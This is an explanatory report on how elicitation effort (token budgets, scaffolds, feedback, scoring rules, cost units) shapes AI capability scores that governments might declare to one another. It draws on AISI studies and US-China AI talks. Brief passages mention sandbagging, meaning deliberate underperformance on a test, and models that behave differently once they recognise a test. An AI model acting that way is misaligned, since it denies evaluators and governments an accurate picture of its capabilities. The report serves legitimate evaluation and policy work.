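# Elicitation effort standards for AI capability scores declared between states

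## Why a capability score needs a statement of effort

An elicitation effort standard is a rule about how hard testers must try to bring out an AI model's capabilities before they score it. If rival governments reported their models' capabilities to each other, the rule would specify how much work, and what kind, must go into each score.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much that work can matter. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated that the best current models had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take a skilled human about 2 hours when each attempt could use 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes). With 50 million tokens per attempt, the estimate rose to about 14 hours.

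Researchers call this length of task the 80% time horizon. The 14-hour figure is the less certain of the two because long tasks are scarce. In earlier work on its cyber tests, AISI warned that its longer estimates relied on only six tasks of eight hours or more. The rise does not depend on those six tasks, since one recent model, taken alone, went from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours over the same range of budgets.

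### What testers do to a model

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on its parameters, often billions of numbers, which a developer sets by training it on large amounts of text and other data. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The AISI benchmark behind the figures above consists of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find and exploit weaknesses in a prepared system to recover a hidden piece of text.

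A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the work testers choose to do after training to bring out what the model can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques. Testers can write prompts that push the model to plan ahead or split a task into parts. They can give it tools, such as a command line or internet access. They can collect several answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise each other's work. They can also build a scaffold, which is software that lets the model act in steps, call tools and manage its memory. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, is not on AISI's list but belongs with these techniques because it too can bring out an ability that prompting alone leaves hidden.

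Testers also decide how long the model may work. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, as opposed to the computation used to train it. The token budget is the cap on the tokens it may read and write in one attempt. Some testers cap the number of steps, the time or the money instead. Such caps keep tests affordable and comparable, and for years they did little harm. AISI explains that many models soon reached a plateau because they lost track of where they were in a task or could not recover from a mistake. A bigger budget therefore mostly raised the cost of the test. In cyber tests, AISI dates the end of this pattern to November 2025.

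Elicitation effort is the amount and kind of elicitation work testers do before they record a score. The elicitation gap is the difference between that score and the one that more or better elicitation would have produced. AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft, and says that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly from one model or task to another. Two competent teams can therefore test the same model on the same benchmark in good faith, make no mistakes, and still report different results.

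People knew the gap could be large well before models could use tens of millions of tokens. AISI's protocol repeats an older estimate that elicitation techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. That estimate describes an earlier generation of models and techniques, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but it explains why a government cannot avoid the problem by declaring how much compute went into training. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in performance as much as if one had been trained with several times more, depending on what their users build around them.

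### What a failed test can show

A score depends on three things: the model $M$, the tasks $T$ and the elicitation effort $e$. Write it as $S(M,T,e)$. The quantity that a worried government wants is the ceiling, the best score that anyone could get from the model with any effort within reach:

$$C(M,T)=\max_{e} S(M,T,e)$$

No tester can try every possible effort, so nobody observes $C$. Testers observe $S$ only at the efforts they tried, and each of those scores satisfies $S(M,T,e)\le C(M,T)$. If a better effort $e'$ exists, the elicitation gap is $S(M,T,e')-S(M,T,e)$.

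A model that completes a task has shown that it can do so under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have put too little effort into eliciting it, and readers can't determine which from the score alone. A low score is therefore a lower bound on capability, and showing that the model can do no more requires further evidence.

The inequality can fail in two ways, both of which make a model look more capable than it is. Luck can push the measured score above the true one, especially on a small benchmark. The model may also score well by recalling answers that leaked into its training data. Extra effort doesn't correct either problem.

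AISI's researchers recommend a capability curve, the score plotted against the token budget, and say that a score is a lower bound if the curve is still rising when the test stops. A score may also be a lower bound if the curve is flat, because a flat curve shows only that more tokens no longer help with the scaffold, tools and prompts used in the test. A better scaffold might make the curve rise again.

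AISI still uses a low cap because scores also serve to compare models. It acknowledges that its tests understate what models can do when run with the 2.5 million cap and a simple scaffold, but these limits leave enough failures to measure time horizons and compare them across models. Without the cap, success rates on its narrow cyber tests were so high that the researchers could not calculate a horizon. Even with the cap, the tests were nearing the limit of what they could measure. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded on the longest tasks nearly every time. The article also reports AISI's caution against reading any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability.

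Comparing models thus requires equal effort on each, though the amount matters less as long as the tasks still show differences between them, while finding a model's ceiling requires as much effort as testers can manage, even if no two models get the same treatment. A declared score is a test result that one state reports to another as a statement of a model's capability, and governments would want to use it for both purposes.

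### Why rivals would declare scores, and how honest scores mislead

Diplomats have long used confidence-building measures, which help states understand each other's intentions and forces, usually without limiting those forces. Examples include hotlines and advance notice of military exercises. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, thirty-five states agreed to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead, so that a neighbour would not mistake an exercise for an attack.

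A declared score would serve the same purpose for AI. A government that knows roughly what a rival's models can do has less reason to assume the worst or to rush its own models into use for fear of falling behind. But unlike a troop count, a capability score means much the same to the state that sends it and the state that receives it only if it comes with a statement of the effort spent on elicitation. AISI's estimates for cyber tasks show this problem.

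| 80% time horizon | 2.5 million tokens per attempt | 50 million tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Best current models | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |

Suppose State A has models as good as the best in the table and tests them with 2.5 million tokens, while State B has only the weaker model and tests it with 50 million. A declares a horizon of 2 hours and B declares 4. Both declarations are true, but B appears to be ahead by a factor of two. If both states used 2.5 million tokens, A's horizon would be three times as long as B's, and if both used 50 million, it would be three and a half times as long. A's government may decide that it has to catch up with a rival it already leads, while B's government may relax.

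A correction factor would not fix this. The twentyfold increase in budget multiplied one horizon in the table by six and the other by seven, and AISI found that newer models generally gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, every model AISI tested levelled off within its usual budget, so extra tokens brought no further gain. To correct a score, the receiving state would have to know how the model's performance on that benchmark changes with effort, and only the state that ran the test has that information.

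Unequal effort can also create distrust between states later. Suppose a state honestly declares a low score from a low-effort test, and its rival then gets hold of the model, tests it harder and finds much more capability. The rival will probably suspect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) rather than a smaller token budget, because the two look alike from outside. A government that wants to seem weaker than it is also has a real temptation to choose a small budget and a plain scaffold, then report the result accurately. A statement of effort would not prevent this, but it would let other states see the choice.

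How much effort is enough depends on which attackers the receiving state is concerned about. AISI uses elicitation to model different attackers, who vary in technical skill, knowledge of the field and access to computing power. A score from modest effort may be a good estimate of what a small criminal group could do with a model. It is a much weaker guide to what the intelligence service of a large state could do, and a rival government will worry about that user most.

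Since no state declares scores in this way, the evidence on effort comes from organisations that test models for other reasons, including AISI. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates American models and has published scores for Chinese ones. METR, an American nonprofit, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. In China, the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, publish risk evaluations of advanced models.

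### Where the diplomacy stands

Officials from the two countries with the strongest models, the United States and China, met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. In September 2026 the two sides also discussed AI during a round of trade consultations in the United States. China's commerce ministry called this their first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington produced something more formal. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports statements from both governments announcing a channel for AI-related incidents. The White House fact sheet, which Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes, also set up a dialogue "to exchange views on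 risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

Neither part of the agreement obliges anyone to report what a model can do. Even for the incident channel, it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

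Before the November AI dialogue between China and the United States, American specialists gave testing more prominence than a Chinese preview did. 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which drew on people involved in the negotiations, listed common grades of risk, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider framework in which China and other countries would have a full say. It did not list test scores, although two governments could hardly grade risks together without some shared way of measuring them. At a Brookings Institution event in October, covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to evaluate loss-of-control risks and how to test systems that may behave differently once they recognise a test. He argued that such exchanges could improve safety practice without binding either side.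 James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now, partly because the data for such negotiations do not exist. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

The clearest official sign of interest came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on November 10, a week before President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Bessent expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A common rule on effort could plausibly start there, although exchanging best practices is some way short of exchanging scores.

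After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said in Washington that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), doesn't mention testing or evaluation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account has Xi calling for coordination against AI security risks but describes no specific safety mechanism. Udinmwen (2026) reported on November 28, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. It is unclear whether the leaders' meeting counted as the promised November exchange. No published account describes a separate session or shows that the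 two sides compared testing practices.

The United States and China have no agreed standard for declared scores, and neither has publicly committed to declaring them. In a November 24 opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argued that an incident channel is useful only once something has gone wrong, and that the natural next subject is what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

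## Inference compute: how the token budget changes the score

The token budget is the part of elicitation effort that two governments could most easily state as a number. AISI researchers measured its effect in several fields in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They gave models from two American developers budgets far above the usual ones and recorded how the scores rose.

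### The June 2026 study

The main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI. Stronger models have since replaced them, so the results are useful here mainly for showing how scores change with the token budget.

The models worked on five benchmarks: TerminalBench 2.0 (86 command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (100 changes to real software projects), FrontierMath (12 expert-level mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam (100 questions from many disciplines), and HealthBench (100 difficult health conversations). A grading model marked the HealthBench responses against physicians' criteria. The researchers added earlier AISI data on two cyber tests, in which ten models had attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks and five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network.

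Every model in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold, a loop in which the model reasons, acts, reads the result and repeats. Each model made five independent attempts at each task under each of two feedback conditions. Token caps per attempt ranged from 5 million on Humanity's Last Exam to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. In the cyber data, the caps were 50 million for the capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million for The Last Ones.

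No model in the main experiment could take in that much text at once. The smallest limit, or context window, was 200,000 tokens. When an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold had the model summarise its earlier work and replaced the full record with the summary, a technique called context compaction. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but a second model ended the attempt if it judged that three or more submissions in a row meant the same thing.

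In the condition without feedback, the model got the same acknowledgement after every submission. With "oracle" feedback, it learned whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and a fully correct answer ended the attempt. On the cyber tests, the model always learned when it had succeeded.

Both conditions used a generous scoring rule that counted an attempt as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. In the condition without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks when only the first or last submission counted. Two states that agreed on a token budget but not on this scoring rule would still get different results.

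### What the larger budgets added

McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at their caps with scores at the budgets typical of published evaluations. Where those budgets spanned a range, the researchers used its upper end for the comparison.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Cap in the study | Gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
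| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's raw gain is small, but its token budget rose only from 7.3 to 10 million. The last column adjusts for this by dividing each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets. By that measure, TerminalBench scores were rising almost as fast as FrontierMath scores, while SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench scores had roughly levelled off under this scaffold. Gains varied widely between models, with a spread of about 11 points around the average gain on FrontierMath and 10 on Humanity's Last Exam.

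A month later AISI reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, by about 25%. AISI does not specify whether this means percentage points or a relative rise. The figure seems to contradict the table, mostly because the starting points differ. Published TerminalBench budgets run from about 1 million to 7.3 million tokens, and the top of that range corresponds to the longest time limit on any task, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. Published SWE-Bench Pro budgets run from 473,000 to 16 million tokens, a range that includes the whole increase from 1 million to 10 million. How much performance a tester misses therefore depends on the budget, from a great deal at the low end of normal practice to little at the high end.

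Readers often cannot tell whether a published score came from a small or a large token budget. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources on these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token budget.

### The slope where the test stops

Several researchers now want evaluators to publish the capability curve instead of one score. Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, proposed using such curves in the frameworks that developers apply to dangerous capabilities as well as in benchmarks. The most important part of the curve is its right-hand edge, since a curve that is still rising there gives only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues measure the rise over the last doubling of the budget:

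$$g_{\text{cap}}=\frac{y(\text{cap})-y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10}(2)}$$

Here $y$ is the score in percentage points. A doubling is about 0.301 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so dividing the gain from the last doubling by 0.301 gives the gain from a tenfold increase at the same pace. Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks with 5 million tokens and 63% with 10 million. The slope is 3 divided by 0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. The model would solve about 73% with 100 million tokens if the pace held, but the formula does not guarantee that it will.

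The researchers describe a slope below 1 point per tenfold increase in the token budget as "weak remaining growth". That is less than 0.3 points over the last doubling, a very small margin for samples of this size. A benchmark of 100 tasks with five attempts each yields 500 attempts, so a single success in the second half of the budget adds 0.2 points to the score and about 0.7 to the slope. The curve is therefore "flat" with one such success and "rising" with two. On FrontierMath, with 60 attempts in each condition, one late success produces a slope above 5. The threshold is reasonable for describing a chart, but a formal finding based on it would need far more attempts or a stated margin of error.

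By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. Evaluators usually plot such results on an axis where each step multiplies the budget, so the gains form a straight line. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* cautions that people misread these charts, because steady gains require exponentially more spending. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. At the same pace, reaching 55% would take 1.25 billion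 tokens.

### Why newer models gain more

McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations task by task. A newer model could solve tasks that older ones could not (reach), solve the same tasks more often (reliability), or solve them with fewer tokens (efficiency). Reach improved on all six benchmarks they analysed this way, which excluded The Last Ones, while reliability improved on five and efficiency on four. So most of the progress came from harder tasks, many of which take a long time to finish. A larger token budget does not help a model that cannot make a start on such a task.

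On some benchmarks, newer models also gained more from extra tokens once they had started to succeed. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the rank correlation between a model's release date and its gain per tenfold increase in tokens was 0.94, where 1 would mean that every newer model gained more than every older one. The correlation was 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. The samples are small, with six models on most benchmarks. AISI also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the benchmark.

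Models may use more tokens because they take on longer jobs, which cost more whoever does them, or because they spend more on a given job relative to what a person would charge for it. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that people confuse the two, and says that longer jobs probably explain most of the change during 2025. The argument relies on charts of invented data, so its account of the trend is a hypothesis. If it is right, a model with a small token budget fails long tasks for much the same reason that a person would fail to finish a day's work in an hour.

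### Long tasks and the apparent speed of progress

AISI has some direct evidence that longer tasks need more tokens. Its researchers took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of their own cyber tasks, and compared the time a skilled person needs for each with the fewest tokens any tested model had needed. Tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time, or somewhat more slowly. The fitted exponent was between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that took a person twice as long needed 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI also suggests that a minute of human work takes thousands of tokens, an hour takes millions and a week takes billions. This rule of thumb is only a rough guide, because it is steeper than the fitted exponent implies and the detailed paper has not yet been published. On either estimate, a fixed token cap doesn't affect short tasks but makes sufficiently long ones impossible.

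The token budget has its most extreme effect on scores in The Last Ones, a test in which the model must break into a simulated corporate network and steal data from a protected database. The task has 32 steps, which AISI groups into 9 milestones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens, so under the 2.5 million token cap of AISI's standard cyber tests, even models that can complete the task would have recorded no completions.

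Folkerts and colleagues, from AISI and Irregular, described the range in a March 2026 paper. McFadyen and colleagues report that it was run with budgets of 10 to 100 million tokens, at up to about $80 per attempt, and that differences between leading models often showed more clearly at the high end. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Two of the five models in the June study had levelled off by 100 million tokens: Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had got about as far as it could, and Mythos Preview, which was already completing most of the milestones.

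Because newer models gain more from large token budgets, a cap also makes progress look slower. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon on its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. When it later re-estimated the trend for models from the past year, the slope was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A slope 60% steeper divides the doubling time by 1.6, which would shorten 4.7 months to about three. This is only an illustration, because the 4.7-month estimate covers a different period. A government that planned around its rival's low-budget scores would underestimate the rival's current capabilities, and the error would grow each year.

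The exact size of that effect is doubtful. In May AISI could not calculate horizons without the 2.5 million token cap, yet two months later it published them at 50 million tokens. It used a penalised fit, a statistical method that keeps an estimate within bounds when there are few failures in the data. The longest task in the May suite would take an expert 12 hours, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, its 14-hour horizon is longer than any task the models attempted. The claim that the trend steepens with a larger budget is more credible than the 60% figure, because the gap between older and newer models also widens on several other benchmarks.

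### One long attempt or several short ones

A budget of 10 million tokens can cover one attempt of 10 million or ten attempts of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by reanalysing their existing attempts, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten short attempts solved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget at the cap raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%. It added 6 points on TerminalBench and only 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, where each attempt has to be long to make progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, the ten short attempts did better only once the total reached 23 million tokens or more. Splitting also helps newer models less. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split into ten attempts.

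Taking the best of ten attempts raised the score most on HealthBench, from 50% to 78%, although longer attempts had barely helped there. A score that stays flat as a single attempt gets longer can therefore still rise a lot with repeated attempts, though part of this rise may come from grading errors. The model that graded HealthBench was erratic, and the researchers argue that its errors cancel out because they go in both directions. That holds for an average but not for a best-of-ten score, because the top-scoring attempt will often be one that the grader marked too generously.

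Counting any success also assumes that somebody can pick out the right answer. An attacker usually can, because an exploit either works or doesn't, but someone asking an expert question outside their own field usually can't. The same issue arises within a single attempt. Resubmitting answers to Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points with feedback on whether each was correct and 9 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success. Testers who supply feedback should be able to name a real user who would have it.

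A model that solves a task once may not solve it reliably. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that succeeds 10% of the time therefore has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. To limit the role of luck, McFadyen and colleagues count a task as "unlocked" only if the model solved it in at least two attempts. In five attempts, the same model has a 41% chance of at least one success but an 8% chance of two or more.

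GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, which would support saying either that it can complete the range or that it usually fails. The first statement matters to a thief who can retry unnoticed, and the second to a commander who gets one chance. METR (2026), in a note on measures of ability, describes a measure suited to each. For the commander, it is $-\log_{10}(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success. This counts "nines" of reliability, so 90% success scores 1 and 99% scores 2. For the thief, it is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. If an attempt costs $80 and succeeds three times in ten, a success costs about $267 on average.

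### Which unit to write the budget in

AISI counts total tokens, which covers everything the tested model reads and writes, including its reasoning. This is easy to record, but it favours models that do more computation per token. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model had used nine times as much training compute, and it scored higher at every token budget. It also applies 5.1 billion parameters to each token, compared with 3.6 billion for the smaller model, so an equal number of tokens gave it roughly 40% more computation. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, so the same page can use more of one model's token budget than another's.

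In a long attempt, much of the token count is repetition, because the model rereads its record at every step. Servers can store (cache) the processed text so that rereading it takes little computation. CAISI sets its budgets in weighted tokens, which count some tokens more than others and are defined in an appendix to its 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The choice of weights also determines which models get more room to work. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it allowed 1 million weighted tokens on two benchmarks and 500,000 on a third, SWE-Bench Verified. Comparing those figures with AISI's 2.5 million total tokens requires knowing the mix of tokens in each attempt. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' and gives differences in token budgets as one likely reason.

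Money seems to solve the weighting problem, since prices already distinguish the kinds of token. But the prices themselves differ in structure. Those that CAISI used, in dollars per million tokens, were:

| | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.74 | 0.0145 | 3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.75 | 0.075 | 4.50 |

An attempt might use 10 million tokens, of which 9.5 million are reread, 0.4 million are new input and 0.1 million are output. With caching, it would cost about $1.18 on DeepSeek's model and $1.46 on OpenAI's. Without caching, it would cost about $17.57 on DeepSeek's and $7.88 on OpenAI's. A money cap would therefore favour either model depending on whether caching is used, which has nothing to do with ability. In CAISI's comparison across seven benchmarks, limited to tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek's model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more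 expensive. A price may also reflect a subsidy or a profit margin, and a state that runs a model on its own machines can set almost any price for it.

The AI performance a dollar buys also changes quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one widely used index falls by a median factor of 73 a year, though other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000. A cap written in dollars would therefore loosen every month without anyone amending it. But a budget in money can include costs that a token count misses. METR (2026), which studies how well AI systems improve the training of a small language model, adds up the costs of tokens, computing time for experiments and human labour so that it can compare the systems with people on the same budget.

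Limits on elapsed time favour whoever has the fastest chips and the least crowded servers. Under a limit on steps, later steps use more tokens, because the model rereads a record that grows as it works. Published SWE-Bench Pro tests allow between 50 and 250 steps, and McFadyen and colleagues found that this fivefold range in steps is equivalent to a 34-fold range in tokens.

Measuring the budget in computing operations would avoid the problems caused by prices and by differences in how models divide text into tokens. Governments already use operation counts to set thresholds for training. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* cites the European Union's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations and an American reporting rule, since rescinded, at $10^{26}$. But for inference, the count depends on the model's internal design, which developers of closed models often keep secret.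 A cap on operations would also favour models that use few parameters per token, which is the opposite of the bias in a token cap.

The best measure of inference compute to report with a declared score seems to be total tokens, broken down into new input, cached input and output. A receiving state could apply its own weights or prices to these counts, but it could not recover them from a dollar figure.

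### What a run costs, and what it can replace

A government can still afford generous token budgets. In the March study, AISI paid about $10 on average for a cyber attempt with a 50 million token limit, and less than $60 for the most expensive attempt. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Irregular's attempts cost from under $1 to nearly $100 each. General benchmarks can also be expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of one run of GAIA, a test of general assistants, at up to $2,829 before savings from caching. The cost rises with the number of repeats and the length of the tasks. On Epoch AI's MirrorCode, where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

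Inference compute can also partly replace training compute. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and compared how many tokens the best in each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about $10^{25}$ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about $10^{24}$ needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as an increase of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of about 14. Both figures fall within an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting training compute tenfold requires 10 to 100 times more inference compute. In every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, returns diminished and scores eventually levelled off, so top scores still needed a large training run as well as a large token budget.

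### Minimum informative budgets

AISI is trying to define what it calls minimum informative budgets, beyond which extra tokens no longer let a model solve new tasks. These budgets will differ enormously between benchmarks. With the June study's scaffold, 16,000 tokens would be enough for HealthBench, but the capture-the-flag curve had not flattened at 50 million tokens for any of the ten models. METR points out that a score at the plateau isn't well defined if the curve never plateaus. In that case, a tester can report only the slope and the largest token budget it could afford.

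Irregular suggests choosing the budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is high with a tiny budget because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for estimating what an attack would cost, but the score at that budget can still be well below the ceiling that a worried government wants to find. In the March study, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

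Testers could avoid much of the expense if they could forecast a model's score at a large token budget from runs at small ones. The steady gain per doubling of the budget on cyber tasks suggests this may be possible, but AISI lists it as an open question and was still developing methods in July. On some tasks, small runs are weak evidence of what a larger budget would achieve. Anyone who ran The Last Ones with 10 million tokens would have seen no completions, and would have had to guess from partial progress whether 100 million would bring any. Past models are also a poor guide, because on FrontierMath the scores of the two oldest models levelled off early while those of most later models kept rising.

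The method used to obtain the curve also poses a problem. McFadyen and colleagues derived theirs from long attempts by noting when each success occurred. METR observes that this matches the results of separate runs at smaller budgets only if the model does not plan around the budget it expects. A model that is told it has 1 million tokens may work quite differently from one that has used 1 million of its 50 million tokens, and METR says it is unclear how large this effect is in practice.

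The savings available now come from repeating tasks fewer times. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimated success rate is precise enough, which saved between 57% and 97% of planned runs on public benchmarks. The tool requires extra data when the estimated rate is below 1%, because a safety test may be meant to detect a single rare success. But it doesn't shorten individual attempts, so a task that takes 50 million tokens to solve still takes 50 million. A convincing forecasting method would have to predict a new model's scores at 50 million tokens from runs at, say, 5 million, and full-length runs would have to confirm those predictions.

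## Scaffolds and tools: the software around the model

Two testers can give the same model the same token budget and still get different scores if they use different scaffolds. A language model only produces text, and the scaffold (which many researchers call a "harness") turns that text into actions.

### One task from prompt to answer

ReAct is a common scaffold in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result in a loop. AISI includes a version in Inspect, its open-source software for running tests, and recommends this version as the baseline for judging more elaborate scaffolds. AISI's *ReAct Agent* uses a capture-the-flag task on a Linux machine as its example.

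The scaffold first sends the model a prompt with the tester's instructions, the available tools, and standard advice to reason before acting and to submit an answer when done. The model replies with its reasoning and a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a directory. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation, and calls the model again. If the model replies without using a tool, the scaffold prompts it to continue or submit.

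The record grows with every step, and by default the attempt ends when the record fills the context window. Testers can instead turn on compaction, which AISI sets to start when the window is 90% full. The model finishes by calling a "submit" tool, and a scoring program checks the answer. AISI's *Agent Basics* advises testers to always set a limit on messages, tokens or time, because a model that gets stuck might otherwise never stop.

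*MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a scaffold $h$ by three procedures. $C_h$ selects the model's input, $U_h$ carries out the model's actions, and $T_h$ ends the attempt.

At each step the model receives $C_h(s)$, the part of the current state $s$ that the scaffold selects, and returns an action $a$. The scaffold then applies $U_h$ to $s$ and $a$, which gives an output and a new state. The model supplies only $a$, and testers choose everything else except the task.

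### Changing the scaffold and nothing else

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants. Each model was meant to attempt every question three times with each scaffold, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished. The first scaffold was Inspect's ReAct loop. In the second, the model alternated between planning, acting and rating its own work. In the third, it wrote a plan without using tools and then carried it out from a fresh prompt. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the second scaffold. GPT-5.5's scores with its best and worst scaffolds differed by only 6 points.

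The 28-point gap for Opus excludes runs that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's service. It shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as wrong answers, as they do in Starace's primary analysis. Differences in tools may also explain much of the gap. The ReAct scaffold had a web browser where the other two had web search, and it had no text editor. Opus gained about equally from the two scaffolds that shared a tool set. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, provides a cleaner comparison. It answered only 23% of the easier questions correctly with the plan-first scaffold, clearly below its score with planner-actor-rater and the same tools.

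Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models, seven scaffolds and 274 tasks, found that higher-scoring models were less sensitive to the scaffold by one measure (a rank correlation of −0.73). When only full-credit answers counted, there was almost no relationship (+0.16). Governments should not expect scores to stop depending on the scaffold as models improve.

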